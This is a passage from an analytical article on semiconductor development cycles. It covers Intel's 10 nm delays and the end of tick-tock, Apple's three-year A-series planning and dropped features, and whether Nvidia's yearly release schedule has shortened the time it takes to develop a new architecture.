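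According to Cutress, by 2021 Intel had several microarchitectures ready for when its process technology matured. Designs lose value during the delay because architects choose features to compete with rival products of a particular year, but the chips go on sale against those of a later year.

Intel could not simply send a waiting design to an older production line, because engineers draw a chip's layout for a particular process, with its own transistor sizes and wiring rules. Park notes that the cache (the fast memory on the processor) and the circuits that carry signals in and out depend especially on the manufacturing technology. In one of Intel's two-core chips, the cache alone took up more than 30% of the area. A new microarchitecture also tends to need more transistors than the old one, because its architects expect a new node to make room for more.

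Intel eventually reworked a 10 nm design for its older 14 nm process, which engineers call a *backport*. Rocket Lake, the desktop processor it released in March 2021, used the core design from Ice Lake. The larger transistors made each core bigger and caused it to use more power, and the top model had eight cores, compared with ten in its predecessor, Comet Lake. Desktop customers finally got a new microarchitecture, which laptops had been using since 2019.

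By then Intel had changed its policy. At an event for journalists in December 2018, its managers said they would stop tying new designs to a single node. Cutress reports that, to depend less on any one process, Intel was also considering outside factories for some of its most advanced products and planning to build Meteor Lake, a PC processor due in 2023, from several smaller pieces of silicon. A company can make each such piece in a different process, so a late node doesn't have to delay the design of every piece, though the company still can't sell the processor until all the pieces are available.

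### Was manufacturing the real cause?

Demerjian argued that Intel's tick-tock scheme had worked well until recently but had to end, and that most people were wrong about why. Several other causes are plausible.

Intel's designers may have been slowing down too. Even before the trouble with 14 nm, more than two years passed between Sandy Bridge and Haswell, and Sandy Bridge took at least as long to develop as Merom. But design was not the main bottleneck in the following years, because Intel completed microarchitectures before the process for making them was ready. Cutress mentions these only briefly and does not name them, so Ice Lake is better evidence. Its core design was on sale in laptops for well over a year before it reached desktops, where it was made on the old node.

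Weak demand may also have made Intel less willing to spend on new processes, but it can't explain why Cannon Lake arrived late and in tiny numbers after Intel had announced it. Revenue in Intel's PC division fell by 8% in 2015, according to AnandTech, and a company in a shrinking market has less reason to hurry. But weak demand doesn't explain why Intel kept launching products regularly or why customers couldn't get enough Skylake chips. The shortage was not universal, since AnandTech also reports that Intel's production yields had recently improved so much that the company thought it had too much supply.

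Pat Gelsinger, who became chief executive in 2021, spoke of restoring discipline within the company. Poor management could have contributed, and this is consistent with the manufacturing explanation, because poor management may be one reason the 10 nm process was late.

Under tick-tock, Intel didn't introduce new microarchitectures on unproven processes, so its engineers avoided having to solve two hard problems at once. This worked well when problems were small enough to fix within a year. But every product depended on the same series of nodes, a weakness that tick-tock's early success concealed. Once a node was two or three years late, the rule also delayed the new microarchitectures that were waiting for it.

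### The promise to restore tick-tock

Gelsinger had previously worked at Intel for 30 years, and Tom's Hardware's *Nehalem lead architect returns to Intel* credits him with developing tick-tock. In March 2021, weeks after taking over, he said Intel had to re-establish tick-tock. According to Cutress, Gelsinger promised a process improvement every year and a steady supply of new microarchitectures.

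He also said that Intel's plans for processors in 2021, 2022 and 2023 were already fixed, and that Intel would regain clear leadership in performance in 2024 or 2025. The development times of earlier Intel chips suggest a similar delay. A chief executive arriving in early 2021 would find the next three years of products well under way, and could do little more than adjust or cancel them.

Gelsinger left in 2024, just as the products he could have shaped from an early stage were starting to appear. *The History of Intel, Part 2* (Maddison, 2026) estimates that AMD now has about half of the desktop market and around a quarter of the server market. These figures show that Intel has not regained the dominance it had when tick-tock was working. They don't settle whether it regained the performance lead, because market share also depends on price and supply.

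Intel's releases since then have also been less regular than under the original scheme. Meteor Lake reached laptops in December 2023, and Arrow Lake followed on desktops in October 2024. Intel had planned to make Arrow Lake on its own 20A process, but dropped that plan and used outside factories, chiefly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, for most of the chip's silicon. Ten years earlier, losing the planned process would have halted the chip. The next new PC design, Panther Lake, reached laptops in January 2026, 15 months after Arrow Lake, with its processor cores made on Intel's new 18A process.

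## How does Apple have a new phone processor ready every autumn?

Every autumn, Apple releases a new A-series chip, the main processor for the iPhone. Its architects start planning each one about three years earlier. Apple designs the chips itself and pays TSMC to make them, so it relies on one manufacturer's successive nodes, much as Intel relied on its own.

### What "three years out" means

Johny Srouji, who ran Apple's chip development, gave the three-year figure in an interview with Lance Ulanoff for the news site Mashable in September 2017. *A11 Bionic* (2017) quotes Ulanoff's statement that Apple's architects "start by looking three years out". The A11, which Apple released that month, was therefore under development while Apple was selling the iPhone 6 with its A8 chip.

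The A8 went on sale in September 2014, 36 months before the A11. If those 36 months are the development time, a yearly cadence puts three programs in development at once (L / c = 36 / 12 = 3). Two months after the A11 went on sale, Srouji described a similar overlap in *Silicon is “Unforgiving,” Says Apple’s Chip Chief Johny Srouji* (Orbach, 2017): "My team is already working on the chips you're going to see in 2020." The 2018 chip was then about 10 months from release, the 2019 chip 22 months and the 2020 chip 35 months.

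Apple could look three years ahead without spending all three years on design. HotHardware's *Apple’s Development Of iPhone X's Muscular A11 Bionic Processor* interpreted Srouji's remark as describing a typical "three-year development cycle", and AppleInsider wrote that the A11 had been in development for three years. But Ulanoff's wording would also fit a small group of architects sketching a plan in 2014, with most of the engineers joining a year later. In that case, development would still take 36 months, counted from the start of definition, but Apple would have only two large design teams at work at any moment.

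A single chip can combine revised parts with new ones. Ulanoff described the A11's processor cores as an "iterative update" of the previous year's, although Apple increased their number from four to six. AppleInsider's *A11 Bionic processor in iPhone 8, iPhone X contains first Apple-designed GPU* reported that the graphics processor was the first Apple had designed itself. Revising a core takes less work than designing a graphics processor from scratch, but Srouji gave no separate dates for the two.

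Apple has enough engineers to work on several generations of processor at once. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 8,000 engineers across 15 design centres, though many of them work on chips for other products. It also reports that TSMC knew Apple's orders three years in advance.

### The neural engine

The A11 was the first Apple chip with a *neural engine*, a block of circuits designed to run neural networks. Srouji called it "a bet we made three years ahead". In the iPhone X it handled Face ID, which unlocks the phone by recognising its owner's face.

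To make such a bet, architects have to reserve space on the chip and assign engineers years before anyone can use the feature. Apple takes less risk than the Intel architects who had to guess in 2004 what computer makers would want in 2008, because it also designs the phone and the software. Srouji told Orbach that Apple therefore knew better than outside chipmakers "where things are going to end up". In 2013 Apple bought PrimeSense, whose depth-sensing technology became Face ID, and Kundojjala and colleagues write that Apple spent four years shrinking the technology to fit in a phone. Its architects could therefore plan the neural engine with at least one likely use in mind.

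Accounts differ on why Apple developed the neural engine. Tim Millet, Apple's vice president of platform architecture, said in The Indian Express' *Top execs explain Apple’s chip philosophy* that computational photography, the use of software to improve pictures, inspired it. Apple first built the capability into its camera processors and later made it a separate block. Punto Informatico's *Apple*, an Italian summary of reporting by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, traces the neural engine to Apple's abandoned self-driving car. Both may have contributed.

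Millet also described a later bet that gives a rough measure of how long an idea takes to reach customers. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in June 2017. Millet said his team saw its potential and made large changes to the neural engine "just in case". Apple's first chips designed to run transformers appeared in 2020, when it introduced the M1 for Macs. The M1 came out in November, 41 months after the paper, which is close to the 42-month average wait at the invented company with 36-month programs and yearly releases.

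The close match is partly luck, since this is one example that an executive recalled years later while promoting Apple's AI hardware. Executives have little reason to tell journalists about bets that failed. But Millet said in the same interview that "we build these SOCs every year" (systems on a chip, which combine a device's main processors on one piece of silicon) and that this lets Apple pick up the latest research. Even with a new chip every year, Apple took almost three and a half years to get this idea into a product.

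### Keeping the date and dropping the feature

Apple times the iPhone for the holiday shopping season, so a late chip would be very expensive. If one part of the chip isn't ready, Apple can leave it out and still launch the phone.

Apple reportedly did this with the graphics processor of the A16, the chip in the iPhone 14 Pro. The claim comes from a December 2022 report in The Information, a technology publication. AppleInsider's *Apple chipmaking stumbles led to less impressive iPhone 14 Pro* says the report drew on four anonymous sources, while MacTech (2022) mentions two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the incident. Other outlets repeated the report, so their articles don't independently confirm it.

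According to the report, Apple's engineers had planned a major improvement in graphics, including *ray tracing*, which makes games look more realistic by calculating how light travels through a scene. Engadget's *Apple's 'unprecedented' engineering snafu* reports that simulations had suggested the design was feasible, but prototypes drew more power than the simulations predicted. The phone could have run too hot and drained its battery too quickly. Apple discovered the mistake late in development and withdrew the design.

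The iPhone 14 Pro went on sale in September 2022 as usual. According to Notebookcheck, it used the A15's graphics processor with minor changes and faster memory. Apple introduced ray tracing a year later in the A17 Pro. Kundu reports in *Apple shows off state-of-the-art lab where its homegrown silicon is designed* that Srouji later named ray tracing as one of the most notable recent additions to Apple's graphics.

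Apple probably had no time to repair the design, since the launch may have been less than a year away when engineers tested the prototypes. The A15's graphics already worked, and moving them to the A16 was relatively easy because TSMC's 4 nm process is a refined version of the 5 nm process it used for the A15.

AppleInsider saw the manufacturing process as another sign that plans had changed, because rumours had pointed to 4 nm and it believed the A16 was a 5 nm chip. Notebookcheck and Cult of Mac both describe the A16 as 4 nm. The two processes belong to the same family, so the different labels are weak evidence of a change of plan. Ray tracing's arrival a year later is better evidence, although Apple could have intended the feature for 2023 all along.

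Apple can tolerate much longer delays for a part it can buy from another company. It bought Intel's modem business in 2019 to make its own cellular modem, the chip that connects a phone to the mobile network. It shipped the first one, the C1, in 2025, after what Kundojjala and colleagues describe as five years of development, with delays. In the meantime, it released new iPhones every autumn with modems from Qualcomm.

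A fixed date can also force engineers to finish sooner. Apple planned to launch the first iPad Pro in spring 2015 with the A8X, a tablet chip from the previous year, but moved the launch to the autumn when other parts of the tablet ran late. *The Most Important Apple Executive You've Never Heard Of* (Stone, Satariano and Ackerman, 2016) explains that the delay gave most of Apple's engineers more time but Srouji much less. The iPad Pro would now appear alongside the iPhone 6s, whose newer A9 would make the A8X look weak. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple's chief chipmaker reveals how the iPad Pro was late*, Srouji started a "crash program" to finish the next tablet chip, the A9X, half a year early.

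The A9X shared its processor cores with the A9, which was already due that autumn. Srouji's engineers therefore had to speed up development of a larger version of a nearly finished chip. Their success doesn't show that Apple could have designed the A9 six months faster.

### How much changed each year

Apple's phone processors have improved by very different amounts from year to year. The table covers the chips in its most advanced phones, and the speed gains are Apple's own claims.

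| Year | Chip | Node | Main changes from the previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A11 | 10 nm | Six processor cores instead of four, first Apple-designed graphics, first neural engine |
| 2018 | A12 | 7 nm | Eight neural engine cores instead of two |
| 2019 | A13 | 7 nm, refined | Processor and graphics up to 20% faster |
| 2020 | A14 | 5 nm | Sixteen neural engine cores instead of eight |
| 2021 | A15 | 5 nm, refined | Five graphics cores instead of four |
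| 2022 | A16 | 4 nm | Faster memory, graphics largely unchanged |
| 2023 | A17 Pro | 3 nm | Ray tracing, six graphics cores instead of five |
| 2024 | A18 Pro | 3 nm, refined | Graphics up to 20% faster |
| 2025 | A19 Pro | 3 nm, refined again | AI circuits inside the graphics cores |
| 2026 | A20 Pro | 2 nm | Graphics up to 40% faster, two neural engines instead of one, 50% more memory bandwidth |

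Apple's phone chips have had six main processor cores since 2017. If the 4 nm process counts as a refinement of 5 nm, Apple moved its phones to new nodes at intervals of one, two, three, and three years. *A20 and A20 Pro Chips (2nm) Expected to Debut* (2025) notes that TSMC made all the chips from the A17 Pro to the A19 Pro with its series of 3 nm processes. Apple could keep releasing a chip every year because TSMC improved each node between these moves.

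Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from memory, has also risen unevenly. GSMinfo's *Процесор iPhone 18 Pro став надто потужним для самого смартфона* gives it as 60 gigabytes per second for the A18 Pro, 76.8 for the A19 Pro and 115.2 for the A20 Pro, a rise of 28% in one year and 50% in the next. The A20 Pro figure is an unofficial calculation, but it agrees with the 50% increase Apple (2026) claims.

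A new chip can get most of its extra speed from a faster clock rather than a better design. Tom's Hardware's *Apple A20 Pro powers iPhone Duo, 18 Pro* reports that the A20 Pro's main cores are 20% faster than those of its predecessor. According to GSMinfo, they run at up to 4.93 GHz, about 670 MHz or roughly 16% faster than before. That leaves only about 4% to come from each core doing more work per clock cycle. These are early figures, and GSMinfo advises waiting for independent tests.

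Unlike Intel under tick-tock, Apple has often combined a new node with major design changes. The A20 Pro had new cores, a new node and new packaging that put the memory beside the processor instead of on top of it. Kundojjala and colleagues describe how Apple kept hundreds of engineers at TSMC's headquarters to help match its designs to each new process. This probably reduced the risk, because Apple's designers could learn about a problem with the process early enough to adjust the chip.

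### Mac chips and the order of release in 2026

Apple's M-series chips for Macs and some iPads share much of their architecture with the A series (Charlton, 2026, *iPhone 18 Pro*), but they have no fixed launch date. After the M1 in November 2020, the next five generations went on sale at intervals of about 19, 16, 6, 17 and 11 months, while the A series stayed close to 12 throughout. Since the two lines have so much in common, the phone's yearly launch is a more likely reason for the A series' regularity than any difference in development time.

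An A-series chip normally gives an early view of the M-series chip that follows, but in 2026 Apple announced the M-series chip first. It introduced the M6, its first 2 nm chip, on 25 August (Apple, 2026) and the A20 Pro on 9 September. Customers could still buy the phone chip first, because the iPhone 18 Pro went on sale on 18 September and Apple's *Newsroom* shows that the new Mac mini with the M6 followed on 22 September.

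Sri Santhanam, a vice president in Apple's chip group, called the change a "historical rewind" in Hindustan Times' *‘A historical rewind’ is reshaping Apple’s silicon strategy*. The article says the M series inspired the A20 Pro, particularly its two neural engines and its handling of heat. The M6 and A20 Pro went on sale only four days apart, so the phone team can't have waited to learn from customers' experience with the M6. The teams must have shared ideas while both chips were in development.

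The latest press reporting also suggests that Apple plans its chips about three years ahead. In July 2026, Punto Informatico, summarizing Gurman's account, reported that Apple had finished designing the M7, due by mid-2027, and had begun work on a server chip for 2029. It also planned M8 chips for 2028, according to the same account. The M7 would come out up to a year after its design was finished, which is close to the shorter end of Electrek's range for car chips.

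Gurman also reported that Apple would skip the more powerful versions of the M6 to reach the M7 sooner. iClarified's *AI Is Reshaping Apple's Mac Chip Roadmap* (2026) describes this as "accelerating the M7 generation". Apple can bring a release forward by cancelling other products and moving their engineers, so an earlier M7 would not show that Apple had found a faster way to design chips.

### Changes to the phone calendar

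Apple unveiled the iPhone 12 in October 2020, a month later than usual. It had already introduced the phone's A14 chip in September, in a new iPad Air (MacRumors, *Apple Executives Discuss the New A14 Chip*, 2020). This suggests that the chip did not cause the delay, although the iPad and the first iPhone 12 models both went on sale on 23 October.

Apple made a larger change in 2026, when it launched the iPhone 18 Pro in September without a standard iPhone 18. TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 18 Preview* cites reports that the standard model will follow in spring 2027. The A20 Pro still arrived on the usual date, so the new schedule had no visible effect on its development. If the standard phone gets a separate A20, that chip could have about six months more development time.

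If Apple continues this pattern, counting every A-series chip will give a release every six months, although each new generation will still arrive 12 months after the last.

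## Did yearly releases shorten the time Nvidia takes to develop a chip?

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, switched to yearly releases in 2024, but there is no sign yet that it develops a new architecture (the basic design that a family of chips shares) any faster than before. It has since released a new data-centre accelerator about once a year. New architectures still arrive about two years apart, as they did before the switch, and upgraded versions of existing designs fill the years between. Rubin, the latest architecture, took at least 26 months to develop, and more likely between two and a half and four years.

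### The one-year rhythm

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the yearly schedule to investors in May 2024. According to CIO Dive, he said that "after Blackwell, there's another chip, and we are on a one-year rhythm". Nvidia had unveiled Blackwell, its newest architecture, two months earlier and had not yet shipped it in quantity. The Verge's *Nvidia will now make new AI chips every year* said that Nvidia would design new chips every year instead of every two, but Huang had spoken only about how often they would come out.

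The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* traces the plan to a presentation for investors in October 2023, before the announcement. In June 2024 Huang named two of the products, Blackwell Ultra for 2025 and Rubin for 2026 (King and Savov, 2024, *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026*). At that time the roadmap ran to 2027, and Huang extended it to 2028 in spring 2025.

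| Planned year | Accelerator | Kind | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Blackwell Ultra | Upgrade | Shipping since July 2025 |
| 2026 | Rubin | New architecture | Shipping since August 2026 |
| 2027 | Rubin Ultra | Upgrade | Officially on schedule, reportedly redesigned and without its new rack |
| 2028 | Feynman | New architecture | Officially on schedule |

Huang left the company in November 2026. Days later his interim successor, Colette Kress, said in Nvidia's quarterly results that "our roadmap is on track".

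### Two years between architectures

Most of the dates below come from Nvidia's launch announcements and earnings calls. The last column gives the first period in which Nvidia reported large sales or full production.

| Accelerator | Kind | Unveiled | First shipments | In volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | New architecture | May 2020 | May 2020 | May 2020 |
| H100 (Hopper) | New architecture | March 2022 | October 2022 | Quarter to January 2023 |
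| H200 | Upgrade | November 2023 | April–June 2024 | Quarter to October 2024 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | New architecture | March 2024 | November 2024–January 2025 | Quarter to January 2025 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Upgrade | March 2025 | July 2025 | Quarter to October 2025 |
| Rubin | New architecture | January 2026 | August 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |

The volume dates depend on what Nvidia was selling. It sold Blackwell chips in large numbers by January 2025, but Nvidia (2025) announced full-scale production of complete 72-GPU racks only that May. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells as an accelerator.)

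The intervals between these products, in the order of the table, are:

| | Between unveilings | Between first shipments |
|---|---|---|
| All products | 22, 20, 4, 12 and 10 months | 29, about 19, about 7, about 7 and 13 months |
| New architectures only | 22, 24 and 22 months | 29, about 26 and about 20 months |

Nvidia has released new products more often since 2024, but it has kept unveiling new architectures at almost exactly the same intervals. The intervals between first shipments seem to be getting shorter, but most of that comes from Blackwell's delay. In May 2024 Huang expected production shipments of Blackwell to begin by July, but they began about six months later. This lengthened the interval before Blackwell and shortened the one after it. If Blackwell had shipped on time, the last two intervals would have been about 20 and 26 months, and Nvidia would seem to be slowing down.

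The two-year spacing is less regular for earlier generations. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Accelerates GPU, CPU, & AI Platform Roadmap* lists Pascal in 2016, Volta in 2018 and Ampere in 2020. But The Next Platform dates Volta to May 2017, which makes the gaps about one year and then three, though the average is still two.

Nvidia also upgraded its chips before 2024. It doubled the A100's memory in November 2020, six months after launch, and unveiled the H200 half a year before Huang's announcement. In 2024, it put these upgrades on a fixed schedule. The schedule resembles Intel's tick-tock, except that Nvidia may introduce a new architecture and a new manufacturing process together, as it did with Rubin.

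### What changes in an Ultra chip

The H200 is the simplest kind of derivative. It has the same computing circuits as the H100 but more and faster memory. Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC*, a German article on a later chip, lists identical speeds for the H100 and H200 in scientific calculations.

The Ultra chips change more. The table compares each one with the chip it follows. The figures come from The Next Platform, except for the B200's memory. "Dies" are the separate pieces of silicon that do the computing. Speed is in petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) on four-bit numbers.

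| | B200 | B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Rubin | Rubin Ultra, as planned in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Memory | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB, newer type | 1 TB, newer type again |
| Four-bit speed | 10 | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| GPU packages per rack | 72 | 72 | 72 | 144 |

The Next Platform lists the B200 with 288 GB of memory, the same as the B300. But Nvidia said in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the B300 had 50% more memory than its predecessor, which implies that the B200 had 192 GB.

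On the same call, Nvidia said that systems built around the B300 had the same architecture, size, and electrical and mechanical specifications as the previous ones. Cloud companies could therefore put them into production with little new engineering. Nvidia did change the chip's relative speed in different *number formats*, which set how many bits it uses for each number. Neural networks can often work with four bits, while many scientific simulations need 64. The B300 is 50% faster than the B200 on four-bit numbers, but its 64-bit speed is 1.25 teraflops (trillion operations a second), according to Hardwareluxx, compared with 37 for the B200.

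A change that large suggests that Nvidia's engineers altered the compute dies as well as adding memory. The B300 still counts as a derivative because most of its design and the whole system around it stayed the same. Rubin, by contrast, has new computing circuits. It more than triples the B300's four-bit speed with the same number of dies and restores 64-bit speed to 33 teraflops.

Rubin Ultra is harder to classify. The Next Platform describes it as "just a doubling up" of the GPU dies, and the planned speed per die is the same as Rubin's. But putting four large dies in one package, and 144 packages in one rack, takes a lot of engineering outside the dies.

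### Rubin Ultra's redesign

Nvidia showed the four-die chip at its GTC conference in March 2026. Shilov wrote in *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU* that the chip was due in 2027, but that he did not know whether it had taped out. It would use a new rack called Kyber.

Within months, Hardwareluxx's *Quad-Die-Package* relayed an account of warping in the large package. Even a few micrometres of warping can prevent some dies from making full contact with the base beneath them. By the end of June, Shilov (2026) had reported in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* that Nvidia had gone back to two dies because of manufacturing concerns. Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* also linked the cancellation of the four-die version to packaging problems.

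In July SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber itself had slipped from 2027 to 2028. The midplane, a large circuit board that connects the computing trays inside the rack, was causing difficulty, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. Nvidia cancelled a fallback that joined two existing racks after cloud companies objected to its layout and the work of running it. James (2026) concluded in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that this left no proven way to connect more Rubin Ultra chips than the current rack holds.

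Nvidia replied that its product roadmap had not changed (TechNews, *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認*, 2026). A week later, Nvidia again called its roadmap "intact" and Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) noted that he did not address the reports about Kyber. The articles about the Kyber rack all rely on SemiAnalysis, so they do not confirm one another.

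Both accounts could be true. A public roadmap mostly gives names and years, so Nvidia could keep to it by shipping a smaller product under the name Rubin Ultra in 2027. Apple reportedly did something similar when it released the A16 on time without the new graphics planned for it. If Nvidia halved the planned package, each chip would have two dies, 78% more memory than Rubin (512 GB), and about the same speed as Rubin. That would be a more ordinary derivative of Rubin than the original plan.

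The timing of the reported change is plausible. Electrek puts the time from tape-out to volume production at 12 to 18 months, so a chip due at the end of 2027 has to tape out in the second half of 2026. In June 2026 Nvidia could still have changed the package without missing its date, particularly if the dies stayed the same.

Nvidia may release a further upgrade to Rubin in the same year as its next architecture, Feynman. In November 2026 it announced Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific simulation, due in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) reports that the chip will have more than 50,000 of Nvidia's basic computing units, compared with 28,672 in Rubin, and infers that it may need four dies. If Feynman also arrives in 2028, Nvidia will release two major data-centre GPUs that year but only one new architecture.

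### Other chips and the rack

Nvidia now sells complete systems, and parts other than the GPU change too, which is an argument against calling every second year's release a refresh. In May 2024, Huang promised new central processors, network cards and switches along with the GPUs. When he presented Rubin in January 2026, it consisted of six chips designed to work together, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). By June, Nvidia (2026) was describing a system of five kinds of rack, including separate ones for storage and networking.

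Most of the larger changes still fall in even years. The table uses Nvidia's plans as of March 2026. NVLink is Nvidia's system for connecting GPUs directly to one another.

| Year | GPU | Central processor | GPU connections | Main rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Blackwell Ultra | Grace, reused | NVLink 5, reused | Oberon, reused |
| 2026 | Rubin | Vera, new | NVLink 6, new | Oberon, revised |
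| 2027 | Rubin Ultra | Vera, reused | NVLink 7, new | Kyber, new |
| 2028 | Feynman | Rosa, new | NVLink 8, new | Kyber, with optical links between racks |

The central processor changes every other year, along with the GPU architecture. The Ethernet switch chip introduced with Rubin will also serve Rubin Ultra. NVLink gets a new version every year from 2026, but Shilov and Tom's Hardware both report that the 2027 version, NVLink 7, keeps the speed of NVLink 6 and lets more GPUs join the same group. The Next Platform had expected the speed to double. Even in 2025, the year with the fewest changes, Blackwell Ultra brought a faster network card as well as a GPU upgrade.

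Kyber was to be the largest change in Nvidia's 2027 release. If it slips to 2028, the 2027 release will be mostly a refresh.

In 2026 Nvidia also began selling processors for running trained AI models, based on technology from the start-up Groq, and it plans new versions in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia made its deal with Groq in December 2025, so much of the work on the first version was almost certainly done before Nvidia was involved. Rubin CPX, a chip for long documents and video that Nvidia had unveiled in September 2025, was missing from the March 2026 roadmap.

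For a customer, a better switch or rack can matter as much as a better GPU. Nvidia claims that Rubin systems running AI agents have ten times the throughput of the previous generation, a far larger gain than the GPU's increase in four-bit speed. But yearly changes to a system can come from separate development programs that each take years. According to Reuters, Huang said in October 2024 that a Blackwell computer had needed seven new types of chip, all reaching production at the same time. Developing six or seven chips in parallel for each architecture takes many more engineers, and one late chip can hold up the others.

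### How long Rubin took

Nvidia's roadmaps give launch years but not the dates when work began. The public record still gives a minimum development time for Rubin. King and Savov described it as "in development" on 2 June 2024, so the count below starts on that date.

| Event | Date | Months since June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Already in development | June 2024 | 0 |
| Taped out, according to Huang | By August 2025 | 14 |
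| Presented as a six-chip system | January 2026 | 19 |
| First samples sent to customers | February 2026 | 21 |
| Full production announced | End of May 2026 | 24 |
| First racks shipped for revenue | August 2026 | 26 |
| End of first quarter of volume sales | October 2026 | 29 |

Nvidia delivered the first Vera Rubin samples to customers in February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* dates the first revenue shipments to August. By December, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026).

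Rubin therefore took at least 26 months to reach customers. The true figure is higher, because by June 2024 Nvidia had already chosen the type of memory and could name a launch year. A better estimate adds the time before tape-out to the time after it. Rubin shipped about 12 months after tape-out, the short end of Electrek's range for car chips. Estimates from Futurum Group and HotHardware put the time from concept to tape-out at 18 months to three years. Together, these give a total of 30 to 48 months, which would mean work began between August 2022 and February 2024.

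That range is based on industry rules of thumb, and Nvidia could fall outside it. Given that range, Rubin may well have been under way before Nvidia adopted its yearly schedule, which became public in October 2023. Feynman, due in 2028, could be the first architecture that Nvidia has developed entirely under the new schedule. Until Feynman ships, the dates of new architectures cannot show much about whether the schedule changed development time.

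Even then, the start of the program will be hard to identify. Huang named Feynman in March 2025, 34 to 45 months before its planned release in 2028, but a chip's name may appear on a roadmap well before or after development starts. Nvidia put an architecture called Volta on its roadmap in March 2013, inserted Pascal ahead of it a year later, and unveiled the first Volta chip in May 2017. Volta may have been little more than a name for a long part of those 50 months.

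The public dates show that programs overlapped. In June 2024 Nvidia had at least three GPU programs under way. Blackwell had not yet shipped in volume, Rubin was in development, and Blackwell Ultra was 13 months from its first shipment. If Blackwell Ultra also needed at least 12 months between tape-out and shipment, its engineers were close to finishing the design. In December 2026 Nvidia again has at least three GPUs under way: Rubin Ultra, Feynman and Rubin HPC.

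Little's law gives similar numbers. If a new architecture takes 30 to 48 months to develop and one ships every 24 months, Nvidia needs an average of 1.25 to 2 architectures in development at once. Upgrades, which also ship every 24 months and take at least 13 months to develop, add at least half a program to that average. These figures cover only the main GPUs, not switches, network cards or central processors.

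Nvidia can afford to run more chip development programs in parallel. Its operating expenses rose 57% from a year earlier, to $9.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026. That total also covers software, sales and administration, so it is not a measure of how many chip designers the company added. Observer reports that Nvidia rents cloud computing capacity, partly to design and test chips.

One late stage seems to have become shorter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that the largest cloud companies put Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Blackwell. Rubin uses a revised version of a rack these companies already knew. This saves about one month out of at least 26.

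Nvidia also called Rubin the fastest product ramp in its history, because it brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Before the quarter ended, Tom's Hardware estimated that this revenue would equal roughly 2,550 to 3,975 racks at $5 million to $7.8 million each. High prices made revenue grow faster than the number of chips. The ramp comes after the design is complete, so a faster one could shorten the wait for a large supply without affecting the years of work before tape-out.

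### The Blackwell mask change

Blackwell is a recent example of an overlapping Nvidia program in which a fault appeared late. In May 2024 Nvidia told investors that the chip was in full production. The forum post *Nvidia FY 2025 Q1 Results out* reproduces an exchange in which an analyst asked when customers would receive it, and Huang answered that production shipments would start that quarter and increase in the next.

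In August, The Information reported that a design flaw would delay Blackwell by three months or more. Nvidia confirmed later that month that it had changed one of the chip's masks to improve the yield, which is the share of manufactured chips that work. Huang said the change did not affect what the chip did, so the engineers did not have to redesign its logic. In October he said the flaw had been entirely Nvidia's fault and that TSMC, which manufactures the chips, had helped the company recover.

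Even a correction of this kind takes months. Production shipments began in the quarter from November 2024 to January 2025, about six months later than Huang had said in May, and Blackwell brought in $11 billion that quarter. Nvidia had said Blackwell was in "full production" roughly half a year before those shipments began, which is a reason to be careful with the phrase.

Blackwell's delay had no visible effect on the next two programs. Blackwell Ultra was due in 2025 and shipped in July of that year, six to eight months after the first production shipments of Blackwell. Rubin was due in 2026 and shipped in August of that year. The June 2024 roadmap gave only years, so either chip could have slipped by a few months and still appeared on time.

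The schedule probably limited the damage in several ways. Blackwell Ultra used the same architecture and manufacturing process as Blackwell, so a correction to Blackwell would also have helped the upgrade. It also fitted into the same system, so the lessons from building the first racks carried over. Rubin was still about a year from tape-out in August 2024, early enough for its engineers to take account of the flaw. Intel's 10 nm delay was far more damaging because every later chip depended on the delayed process, whereas Nvidia's problem was in the chip's design and the manufacturing process worked.

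The release dates don't show whether Nvidia took engineers from later programs to repair Blackwell. If it did, those programs had enough slack to recover; otherwise, it must have had enough specialists to repair Blackwell while others continued to work on the next chip.

### Three teams in the 1990s

Nvidia released chips at short intervals long before it sold AI accelerators. In *The Nvidia Way* (2024), a history of the company, Tae Kim describes how Huang reorganised chip design in the late 1990s. PC makers updated their products every spring and autumn, and a graphics company that missed one of those dates could have its chips left out of the new models. Competitors typically needed about 18 months to develop a chip.

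Huang divided the designers into three teams so that Nvidia could have a new chip ready every six months. One team worked on a new architecture while the other two developed faster derivatives of it. The releases that followed were close to that plan. The TNT2, a faster version of an earlier chip, came out in spring 1999; the GeForce 256, a new design, that autumn; and the GeForce2 GTS, a refinement of the GeForce 256, in spring 2000.

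If three teams each work on one chip at a time and together ship one every six months, they take an average of 18 months per chip (L = N × c = 3 × 6), counting both derivatives and new architectures. Nvidia could therefore release chips three times as often as a competitor with a single team, even if both took equally long to develop each one.

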